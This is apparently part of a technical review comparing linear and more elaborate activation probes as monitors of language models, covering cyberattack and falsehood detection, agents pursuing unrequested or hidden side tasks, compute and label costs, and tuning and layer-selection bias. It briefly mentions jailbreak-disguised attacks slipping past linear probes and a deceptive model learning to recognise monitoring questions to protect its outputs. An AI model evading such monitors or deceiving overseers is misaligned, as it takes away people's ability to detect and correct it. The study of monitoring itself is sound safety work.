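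The designs were much closer on short attacks, where the mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% and the rolling attention probe missed 8.6%. As well as doing poorly on long attacks, the linear probe missed 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreak techniques, while the attention and rolling attention probes each missed 2%.

Kramár and colleagues describe a mean-pooled MLP probe as another baseline but leave it out of their main table of errors, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop in error from 6.2 to 3.5 comes from the attention probe's MLP and how much from weighting the tokens.

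The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When the researchers weighted them a fifth as heavily and chose the thresholds again, the weighted errors were 0.94% for attention, 0.88% for rolling attention and 1.63% for the linear probe. Attention came close to rolling attention even though it missed 92% of the long attacks.

### Seeds, error bars and an automated search

The probes with an MLP start from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different detectors. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds. The table shows the weighted test error, in percent, for the median seed, the seed chosen by validation error, and the seed that did best on the test set.

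| Probe | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| MultiMax | 7.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Rolling attention | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The linear probe hardly varies between seeds, since its training problem has a single best solution apart from ties. The best attention seed had a lower test error than any rolling attention seed, but researchers couldn't have identified it using the validation set, which contained no long prompts. With one seed per design, someone could easily have ranked MultiMax below the linear probe or well above it.

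To compare designs, the researchers resampled the 100 seeds many times, chose the best seed by validation error each time, and counted how often one design had the lower test error. Rolling attention beat both linear probes in every resample and plain attention in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the design from the automated search in only 51%, so the order of those two in the table is not meaningful. When the researchers trained a rolling attention probe but replaced its windows with MultiMax at test time, the test error was slightly lower, at 2.5%. However, this version beat plain attention in just above 91% of resamples, so that advantage is less certain.

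These resamples account for variation between seeds but not for which prompts happened to be in the test set. For most of the probes, the percentages of missed long attacks match whole numbers of prompts out of 231. If that is the size of the test set, then 3.0% and 4.8% are 7 and 11 missed prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The drop from 99.1% to 3.0% is 222 prompts, which is too large to attribute to chance.

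(Choosing one seed isn't the only option. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows McKenzie and colleagues in training three attention probes from different seeds and averaging their scores.)

The linear probe may also have been badly trained. On the public datasets, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with their own software had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. If the same settings hurt the linear probe on cyberattacks, a better fit would probably reduce its errors on short prompts, but it would help much less on long ones, where averaging dilutes the evidence whatever the weights are.

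The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score well. It began with an attention probe and generated about 2,500 designs. An early successful design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, although the system had not been given MultiMax. The final design takes the highest and lowest values over the tokens for each head, and adds gates and penalties on the weights.

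The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the original attention probe and a perfect one, though they believe some of the early improvement came from lucky seeds. The search also had an advantage over the hand-made designs, because the error it minimised was measured partly on long prompts. Even so, its final probe did no better than rolling attention, and on the public datasets it tied with the plain attention probe at a median AUROC of 0.983.

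### Four designs for detecting falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, 2026) compared simple and elaborate probes using far more training data. The researchers collected 163,016 conversations and labelled each by whether the assistant's last reply stated something it had reason to believe was false. The text of each conversation shows what is true, for example because a tool result contradicts the reply. They trained four probe designs on about 153,000 of the conversations, using the same six layers of each language model, from 30% to 90% of its depth.

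| Design | Tokens read | How it combines the six layers | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | last one | averages six linear probes | 24,582 |
| MLP ensemble | last one | averages six MLPs with 256 hidden units | 6.3 million |
| Covariance probe | last exchange | joins the activations, then pools over tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | last exchange | small transformer over tokens and layers | 7.3 million |

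The covariance probe compresses the joined activations to 64 numbers per token. Its final linear classifier takes 64 inputs from the mean of these numbers and 256 from their covariance. The axial probe has four blocks, each applying attention across tokens and then across layers. It has the fewest built-in assumptions about where the evidence is.

The "last exchange" is usually short. In the main test, each conversation was the record of an AI agent at work, and the probe had to detect at each step whether the agent had begun doing something the user hadn't asked for. After the step, the researchers added a question asking whether this had happened, filled in "Yes." or "No." as the answer, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The elaborate probes read all the tokens of this question and answer, while the ensembles read only the last one. This is a different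 problem from finding one passage among a million tokens, because the language model has already processed the long record. The question may also prompt the model to gather the relevant evidence near the end, which would help a last-token probe.

On most of the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear ensemble, 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.98 for both designs that read the whole exchange. Making the classifiers nonlinear closed about half of that gap. The rest could come from reading more tokens, combining the layers before classifying them, or better training. Since the linear ensemble averages six layers, the study doesn't measure what fusion adds to one good layer.

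A gap also appeared when Kimi K3 worked on a second set of agent tasks, where the two sequence-reading designs scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the two ensembles scored 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the question. But on the first set, asking about a hidden side task instead of anything the user hadn't requested raised the linear ensemble's score on Kimi K3 by 0.06, equal to two thirds of its original deficit.

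Designs with similar AUROCs could differ greatly at a low false-positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the covariance probe caught 73% of the relevant steps and the MLP ensemble caught 22%. The next table gives the same measure for four other models.

| Design | Nemotron-3 Nano | Nemotron-3 Super | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
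|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 18.7% | 16.1% | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| MLP ensemble | 23.2% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance probe | 3.2% | 32.9% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial probe | 9.0% | 38.6% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

One of the two sequence-reading designs had the highest recall of any probe on seven of the nine models. The linear ensemble had the highest recall on Nemotron-3 Ultra, by a wide margin, and the MLP ensemble had the highest on Nemotron-3 Nano. A builder couldn't have predicted these results from the AUROCs. The thresholds depend on the 1% of harmless steps with the highest scores, which may come from a few agent runs, so some of these differences might shrink on a new sample.

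Another test, called cue-following, used questions where the text alone doesn't reveal whether the model believes its answer. The researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted the new answer as one it didn't believe. The covariance and axial probes consistently beat both ensembles at recognising such answers. On Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe scored close to the maximum, but so did a method that used no probe and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had been influenced.

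The advantage did not extend to every kind of falsehood. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

The simple probes may again have been tuned less well than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for the linear probes and 32 for each of the other designs. Every design did best at the highest learning rate they tried, and the linear probes' validation loss was still falling steeply there. They acknowledge that a wider search would probably have improved both ensembles. They also chose the settings on Qwen3.5-397B and reused them for other models. This lowered performance only slightly in most cases, but on Kimi K3 the MLPs' validation AUROC was 0.917 with the reused settings and 0.946 with the best ones.

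### More examples and larger models

An elaborate probe has more parameters, so it should benefit more from extra training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by training all four designs on 3,000 to 153,000 conversations. The table shows how much AUROC on the agent tasks rose as the training set grew from 39,000 conversations to the full 153,000, with 95% intervals.

| Design | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
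|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 0.003 (0.001 to 0.005) | 0.004 (0.000 to 0.008) | 0.007 (−0.004 to 0.018) |
| MLP ensemble | 0.006 (0.004 to 0.008) | 0.005 (0.002 to 0.009) | 0.175 (0.154 to 0.198) |
| Covariance probe | 0.007 (0.005 to 0.010) | 0.0005 (−0.003 to 0.004) | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Axial probe | 0.010 (0.006 to 0.015) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.008) | 0.026 (0.022 to 0.030) |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the linear ensemble gained the least and the axial probe the most, as expected, but their gains differed by only 0.007. There was no such pattern on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On Kimi K3, the axial probe gained more than the linear ensemble, but the covariance probe gained almost nothing.

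The MLP ensemble's gain of 0.175 on Kimi K3 is so much larger than the other gains that it seems more likely to reflect a training failure at 39,000 examples than a real need for more data. The researchers drew only one sample of 39,000 examples for that model, and the MLPs used settings that suited it poorly.

In this experiment, probes given more examples were also trained for longer. Each probe went through its data once, in batches of 32, so 3,000 examples gave 94 weight updates, 39,000 gave about 1,200 and the full set gave about 4,800. A linear probe trained on 3,000 examples until its loss stops falling might do considerably better than one stopped after 94 updates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, or show how the designs would compare if each were fully trained at every dataset size.

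The researchers also varied how many of their 28 sources the examples came from, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. With 6,000 examples, using several sources instead of one sometimes raised AUROC, by 0.016 to 0.049 for the two ensembles and by 0.038 for the axial probe. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 sources to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Using more sources helped the simple designs about as much as the elaborate ones.

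The size of the language model had a larger effect than any of this. On Qwen3.5-2B, the four designs caught 1% to 14% of the relevant steps at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-27B, the MLP ensemble, the covariance probe and the axial probe each caught 73% to 75%.

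## What does each probe cost, and which budgets should be equal?

A fair comparison gives every probe the same labelled examples and comparable tuning, because both directly affect accuracy. Differences in the compute needed to run probes rarely matter. For example, on an 8-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on all 32 layers adds less than 0.002% to the operations per token. Compute matters far more when comparing a probe with a monitor that needs its own pass through a language model.

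### Five budgets

"Compute" can mean any of the costs below except labels, and a probe can be cheap by one measure and expensive by another.

| Budget | What uses it up | When it runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Finding and labelling texts | Rare behaviour with a few confirmed cases |
| Extraction and storage | Running the model over the training texts and saving activations | Long texts, many layers, or probes that read every token |
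| Fitting | Computing the probe's weights | Kernel methods with tens of thousands of examples |
| Tuning | Trying another layer, penalty or learning rate | Probes with many settings, or very few validation examples |
| Use | Extra work on live traffic | Monitors that need another pass through a language model |

### Counting labels

Positive examples can be much harder to collect than negative ones. A company that wants to detect when its model lies may have three confirmed lies and millions of honest answers. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positives and either an equal number of negatives or a much larger set (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonesty). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50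 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

Two probes trained on 20 labels each may not have had the same budget if one builder could have added a thousand negatives with no extra effort. Synthetic positives also make budgets harder to compare. When Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini to write enough spam to double the number of positives, AUROC rose by 0.026, about as much as from doubling the real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 worked less well, possibly because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

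A shortage of labels also limits tuning. Tyagi and Heimersheim set no positive examples aside for validation in their main experiments, so they fixed every setting in advance, which favours probes with few settings. The amount of data can also change which probe does best. McKenzie and colleagues found that a mean-pooled probe did best on small training sets, while attention and softmax pooling needed more examples to reach the highest AUROC.

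### Operations per token

For each token, a forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 16 billion operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. Attention to earlier tokens adds about 7% in a 4,000-token text, by the formula McKenzie and colleagues use. A linear probe on one layer multiplies each of 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds the results, which takes 8,192 operations. The next table extends this arithmetic to other detectors.

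| Detector | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Attention with one head, one layer | 16,384 | 0.0001% |
| Linear, all 32 layers | 262,144 | 0.0016% |
| MLP with 256 hidden units, one layer | 2.1 million | 0.013% |
| Gaussian kernel with 1,000 stored examples, one layer | 12 million | 0.08% |
| Separate language model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% |

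During generation, a recursive feature machine takes no more compute than a linear probe if the finished detector only projects each activation onto one direction per layer. Attention pooling also takes little compute because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the probe can keep running totals instead of recomputing its attention weights at every new token.

The largest jump in computation in the table is between probes and separate language models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to recognise unsafe text. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as many extra operations as a rolling-mean probe. It was also more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.971 for the rolling-mean probe and 0.982 for the mean-pooled probe.

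The probe saves compute only if the model it reads is already running. If a company had to run its conversations through a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B just to get activations, the probe would take about eight times as much compute as Qwen3Guard. Anyone who monitors a model through an interface that doesn't expose activations is in this position.

A company can also run the expensive monitor only on difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues scored every conversation with a probe, sent the ones with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reviewing 40% of the conversations, the combination did as well as the same model reviewing all of them without a probe.

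### Saving the activations

Training needs activations for many texts, and builders usually save them so that they can try several probes without running the model again. At two bytes per number, 5 million tokens take up

5,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 41 GB

for one layer and 1.3 TB for all 32. If those tokens form 25,000 texts of 200 tokens each, saving only the mean activation of each text reduces this to 205 MB for one layer and 6.6 GB for all. An attention probe needs the full 41 GB, because it has to learn which tokens to weight.

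Building a one-layer probe can require extracting as many activations as building one that combines all the layers. To choose the best of 32 layers by validation score, the builder has to extract activations from all 32. The one-layer probe saves work only after the layer is chosen.

Disk space is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, and at that price 1.3 TB would cost about $30 a month. Extracting activations from the model can be harder than storing them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes an archive of about 3 TB, mostly hidden states saved during generation. Saving them slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took from several weeks to months.

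### How fitting costs grow

Let n be the number of training texts and d the width of an activation. One pass of logistic regression over mean activations takes about 4nd operations, half to compute the scores and half to compute the gradient. An attention probe does similar work at every token and has two weight vectors instead of one, so with 200 tokens per text, each pass takes about 400 times as many operations.

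Kernel ridge regression compares every pair of texts, which takes about 2n²d operations, and then solves n equations in n unknowns, which takes about n³/3. A recursive feature machine repeats both steps in each round and also computes a d × d matrix and its square root. The d × d matrix has 16.8 million entries for one layer, even with ten training texts.

These are rough operation counts for one layer and one combination of settings. They assume 200-token texts, 200 passes for the two probes that train by repeated passes, and eight rounds for the recursive feature machine.

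| Step | 1,000 texts | 25,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Attention probe | 1 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Kernel ridge regression | 9 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹³ |
| Recursive feature machine | 6 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Running the language model over the texts | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

Fitting the logistic regression to 25,000 texts takes about as many operations as running the model over five tokens. Extracting activations takes more compute than a single fit of any method here. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* likewise reports that generating the models' answers took the most compute and that fitting took little compared with extracting activations.

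Fitting a probe repeatedly can take more computation than extracting the activations. Belkin and Radhakrishnan's team tried 30 combinations of settings for the recursive feature machine. On 32 layers, that makes 960 fits, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for 25,000 texts, which is more than extraction takes. Trying 11 penalties for a linear probe on every layer takes 352 fits but only about 3 × 10¹³ operations.

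Kernel methods also scale badly. With ten times as many texts, extraction takes ten times as much compute, while solving the kernel equations takes a thousand times as much. Treating each of the 5 million tokens as a training example would require a kernel matrix with 25 trillion entries, or 100 TB at four bytes each. At that scale, builders have to use a sample or an approximation. Joining all 32 layers before fitting a recursive feature machine would also be impractical on most hardware, because its d × d matrix would take up 69 GB. Fitting each layer separately avoids a matrix that large.

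### How many tuning trials?

A probe's reported score depends partly on how many settings its builder tried. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. Let V be the validation score of a randomly chosen combination of settings. The expected best of n trials is

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

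where the sum runs over the possible scores v. The term in brackets is the probability that the best of the n trials scores exactly v. In practice, researchers estimate these probabilities from the trials they have already run, so the curve requires no further training.

Suppose half the settings for a linear probe give a validation AUROC of 0.90 and the other half 0.92. For an elaborate probe, 80% of settings give 0.86 and 20% give 0.94. After n random trials, the linear probe's best score is still 0.90 with probability 0.5ⁿ, so its expected best score is 0.92 − 0.02 × 0.5ⁿ. The elaborate probe's expected best score is 0.94 − 0.08 × 0.8ⁿ.

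| Trials | Linear | Elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 0.915 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 0.939 |

The linear probe is ahead with up to six trials and behind with seven or more. Comparing the probes at five trials each or at twenty each would be fair, but the two comparisons would have different winners.

When Dodge and colleagues classified the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression on word counts had the higher expected accuracy for up to 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network had the higher one after that. The best of 50 trials scored 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

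Comparing the probes at equal time instead of equal numbers of trials would have favoured logistic regression for longer. One trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, even though the network ran on a graphics card (GPU) and logistic regression on an ordinary processor. All 50 logistic regression trials would have taken as long as two network trials.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee fairness either, because methods have different numbers of settings and people already know good ranges for some of them. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make the comparison fair, and they ask researchers to report their full search for settings. They sampled 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference, and only 10% gave the number of trials.

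A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with less tuning wins, because a larger search could only raise that method's expected validation score. If the method with more tuning wins, the tuning may be the reason. The linear regressions nearly tied with recursive feature machines despite having fewer settings to choose from, so tuning can't explain why they came so close.

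Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased toward values that are too low when researchers plug in their observed results. The formula draws scores with replacement, so with ten different scores and n = 10, it includes the highest score with a probability of only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Averaging the best score over every possible set of n distinct trials removes the bias, provided the settings were chosen at random.

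### Paying at use or in training

A builder can also use extra computation on the activations before fitting a probe. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested two ways of doing this on a version of ChatGPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, recognising wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

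Prompted probing adds computation each time the probe is used. The builder appends a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and runs a linear probe on the activation at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant evidence at that token. SAE probing instead requires computation in advance, to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The probe then reads the maximum of each selected SAE feature over all tokens and needs no extra pass through the language model.

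With prompting, the model processes more tokens for each added category. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens and each of ten categories has a 30-token question. If the questions come only at the end, the model can read the conversation once and then each question separately, for a total of 500 + 10 × 30 = 800 tokens. If a description of the category also comes before the conversation, the model has to reread the conversation for each category, which takes at least 10 × (500 + 30) = 5,300 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that the questions at the end gave almost all of the benefit, so they used that version in their other experiments.

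The SAE that Tillman and Mossing used had 512,000 features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, then on another 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Running the 8-billion-parameter model over that many tokens would take 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, about 29,000 times as many as extracting activations for the 5-million-token training set. When the probes are in use, computing every SAE feature from activations of width 4,096 would take about 4 billion operations per token, a quarter of the forward pass. But the probes used only about 1,000 features. Tillman and Mossing replaced the SAE's original rule, which keeps the 64 largest features, with a fixed threshold, so a monitor can compute only those 1,000, for about 8 million operations per token.

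Prompted probing performed best with small training sets, and the SAE probe was comparable when there was plenty of data. Both generally beat a plain linear probe on the last token, although the SAE probe did worse than the linear probe on film reviews when there were few labels. Combining prompting with SAE features improved little on either method alone.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on conversations and tested them on other kinds of text. For a given score on familiar data, prompted probes did at least as well as the plain probe on unfamiliar data in all four cases. SAE probes did worse than the plain probe in two. The harassment test set had only 149 positive examples, so small differences between methods on that task are uncertain.

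Some of the SAE's advantage may come from reading every token, since the plain probe read only the last one. Taking the maximum of each raw activation entry over tokens didn't help the plain probe, and averaging over tokens made it substantially worse. But Tillman and Mossing didn't try attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that learned token weights removed much of a similar SAE advantage, so Tillman and Mossing's result doesn't show that the SAE features themselves were worth training.

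Their advice depends on which budget is available.

| Available budget | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Plenty of compute at use | Ask the model directly, as a strong baseline |
| Plenty of compute at use and many labels | Prompted probing |
| Plenty of compute for training and many labels | Linear probe on SAE features |
| Little compute for either | Plain linear probe, with as many labels as possible |

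All the probing methods recognised the model's wrong answers to factual questions much better than asking the model directly did. Tillman and Mossing also worry that a deceptive model prompted with a monitoring question might learn to recognise it and protect its own outputs. A plain probe can't trigger that behaviour because it never shows the model such a question. They didn't test fine-tuned monitors, though they mention anecdotal evidence that a much smaller one matched or slightly exceeded their best moderation results.

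### Parameters, operations, time or money

There is little reason to match the finished probes in size or in the compute needed to run them when testing whether linear probes detect a concept as well as elaborate ones. The elaborate probe should be free to use its extra capacity, and readers can weigh any gain against the extra size and compute if both are reported. Matching is more useful for finding out where a gain comes from or for choosing a detector under a fixed limit, and in those cases it matters whether the budget is measured in size, compute or some other unit.

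Parameter counts are exact and easy to check. Oldfield and colleagues gave their MLP and their polynomial classifier about the same number of parameters, which makes it less likely that one did better only because it was larger. The count is less informative when the probes have different forms or inputs. For example, a linear probe on all 32 layers has 131,073 parameters, and an MLP with 32 hidden units on a single layer has 131,137. The MLP can detect that exactly one of two features is active, which the linear probe can't, but it can't combine evidence from different layers as the linear probe does. A kernel machine has one weight per stored example, so adding training data alone can increase its parameter count.

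Operation counts don't depend on hardware, so they are a good way to compare a probe with a separate language model. They are a poor guide to small delays because they leave out the time to move data and start each calculation. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a linear probe on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B took 0.35 milliseconds to read one token position. The model typically took 10 to 100 milliseconds to read the prompt, about 30 to 300 times as long, but it used at least 59,000 times as many operations. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B had 11 times as many inputs as the one on the smallest model tested but took less than twice as long, so fixed delays account for much of a probe's running time.

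One probe can also be much slower than another without noticeably changing the total running time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that an MLP took 0.15 milliseconds per text, while a small transformer that reads across layers took 5.62 milliseconds, about 37 times as long. But generating and checking an answer took about 4.33 seconds with either probe.

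Wall-clock time captures these effects, and users notice it directly. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a multi-head attention probe attached to Llama-3.2-3B was more than twice as fast as screening prompts with a separate 780-million-parameter model and used 1 GB less memory. But time depends heavily on the software. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, copied the hidden states of every layer out of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their software added 1.0% to 3.3% to the running time, while the next best method added 20.0% to 42.5%. With one plug-in for a popular serving program, users would have waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token.

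An all-layer probe could look too slow to use only because the code that copies its inputs is slow. A probe built into the serving software can avoid most of this delay. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), such a probe added less than 0.5% to the time between generated tokens. When it also ran on the 8,192-token prompts, it added 0.9% to 2.3% to the time before the first token. Timings are most useful when every probe runs on the same hardware with similarly optimised software.

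Money is the only one of these units that can measure labels, storage, engineers' time and processing together. It suits a company's decision better than a scientific comparison, because prices change and differ between buyers. Which method is cheaper also depends on traffic volume. Rereading a 500-token conversation with one 30-token question takes about 8.5 × 10¹² operations on the 8-billion-parameter model. Prompted probing would have to check about 270 million conversations before it used as many operations as running the model over the SAE's training tokens. A company with less traffic would spend less on prompting than on training an SAE, unless a suitable SAE were already public.

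## How should an experiment be designed to show that linear probes match?

The experiment should vary the classifier, the layers and the pooling separately, put equal effort into tuning every combination, and set in advance how large an advantage for elaborate probes would matter. Linear probes match if the results rule out an advantage that large. Most published comparisons can't rule it out because they test too few texts or datasets. Picking a layer by its test score can also shift the result by as much as the gap between the probes.

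### Eight arms instead of two

Comparing a mean-pooled linear probe on one layer with an attention-pooled MLP on every layer changes the classifier, the layers and the pooling rule at once. A factorial design instead tests every combination of the two classifiers, two layer choices and two pooling rules, which makes eight arms. Here are invented AUROCs for such an experiment.

| Classifier and layers | Mean pooling | Attention pooling |
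|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| Linear, all layers | 0.944 | 0.964 |
| MLP, one layer | 0.942 | 0.962 |
| MLP, all layers | 0.946 | 0.972 |

The most elaborate probe beats the simplest by 0.032, but the best linear probe beats the simplest by 0.024. Comparing each MLP probe with the linear probe that has the same layers and pooling gives an estimate of the MLP's effect. The four differences are 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.008, which average 0.0035.

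The last difference is larger because the MLP gains more when it also has all the layers and attention pooling. Someone who changed one ingredient at a time, always starting from the simplest probe, would miss this interaction. They would find gains of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.020, and expect a total of 0.026.

Interactions can also favor the linear probe. In Bakker and Louizos's experiments, reading every layer barely changed the linear probe's AUROC but lowered the MLP's considerably. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) crossed classifiers with layers on seven benchmarks in *Aggregate and conquer*, the preprint on recursive feature machines. They read only the last token, so their results can't show how classifier or layer choice interacts with pooling.

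The linear probes should get everything the elaborate probes get, including all the layers, all the tokens and the same number of tuning trials. The layer should also be selected separately for each type of probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* saves compute by selecting one layer for all its probes, based on cross-validating a difference-in-means probe at each of 32 layers on the training data. This can't leak test data, but the best layer for difference-in-means may not be the best for an MLP.

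### Choosing a layer without the test set

Picking the layer with the best test score overstates the probe's accuracy, even if every layer is equally good. If the probes on 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 400 texts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 4 points too high on average. Layers carry much of the same information, so their errors are correlated and the real effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 1.3 points.

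Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured this selection optimism in *Character Information in Language Models* by training linear probes to recognise properties of words, such as the last letter, at 12 layers of each of 16 models. Depending on the task, accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher at the best layer than at a layer chosen on other data, a difference at least as large as many of the gains that researchers report for elaborate probes.

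| Change | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Choosing the layer by test score (Acharya and colleagues) | 0.001 to 0.019 accuracy |
| Polynomial instead of linear, harmful prompts (Oldfield and colleagues) | 0.009 F1 |
| MLP instead of linear, harmful prompts (Oldfield and colleagues) | 0.005 F1 |
| All layers instead of one, logistic regression, HaluEval questions (Beaglehole and colleagues) | 0.007 accuracy |
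| Recursive feature machines instead of logistic regression, all layers, HaluEval questions (Beaglehole and colleagues) | 0.003 accuracy |

Choosing the best configuration by test score favours the method with more configurations to choose from. If a researcher picks the best of 32 layers this way for the linear probe and compares it with a single all-layer MLP, the linear probe's score will be biased upwards, which could produce a false match.

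The bias can be much larger than 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested probes on models of brain recordings in 36 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, a middle layer had seemed to beat the model's output but did worse when the layer was chosen on validation data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a negligible bias of 0.010 or less for hallucination probes. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the bias is largest when there are few examples and many dimensions, which is usual in probing.

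Nested cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher splits the texts into, say, five outer folds and sets one aside. They use ordinary cross-validation within the other four to choose the layer and all other settings, then refit the probe on those four and score it once on the fold set aside. They repeat this for each outer fold and average the five scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends making every choice in the inner loop, including preprocessing, thresholds and even the type of classifier.

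With five outer folds, three inner folds, 32 layers and ten penalties, the search takes 5 × 3 × 32 × 10 = 4,800 fits. For logistic regression on 1,000 texts, these fits still take less than 1% of the computation needed to extract the activations. If labelled texts are plentiful, one validation set and one large test set serve the same purpose with less work.

The resulting score describes the whole selection procedure, not one layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its layer selection on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 came first in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the remaining 21.

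Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was not fully nested. They chose the layer for each test fold by probe accuracy on the other two folds, but those probes had been trained partly on the test fold. Their range of 0.001 to 0.019 is therefore approximate. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared properly nested cross-validation with ordinary cross-validation at a fixed setting. The ordinary version scored 0.005 higher on one model and 0.026 lower on another.

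Researchers can also overfit by hand when they repeatedly adjust a method after looking at its results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), a study of how well models predict life outcomes, guards against this by using only 2,121 of its 4,242 cases during development. The researchers plan to run the final procedure once on the other half, after reviewers have commented.

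### Keeping near-duplicates together

Nested cross-validation doesn't help if the same material appears on both sides of a split. Two texts from one template, two turns of one conversation, or a sentence and its translation can have nearly identical activations, so a probe that memorises one will get the other right. Flexible classifiers can memorise more, so a leaky split could favour an MLP by making it look better than it would be on new texts. Assigning each group of related texts to a single fold, in both the inner and outer loops, prevents this.

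Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their method. With a pool of about 100 words and random splits, a probe on Qwen3-8B identified each word's most frequent letter with an accuracy of 1.000. When they kept the test words out of the training data, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the commonest answer. But that second figure was misleading too, because each fold had only about 26 training words. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words and the same kind of split, the probe reached 0.845. (The runs also differed in other ways, so the contrast is only a rough guide.)

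Sometimes the group to hold out is a model rather than a text. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of a language model so that each one hid a secret word. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probes may have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word, because examples from the same copy appeared in several folds. Holding out whole copies would separate the two explanations.

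### Ruling out a gap that matters

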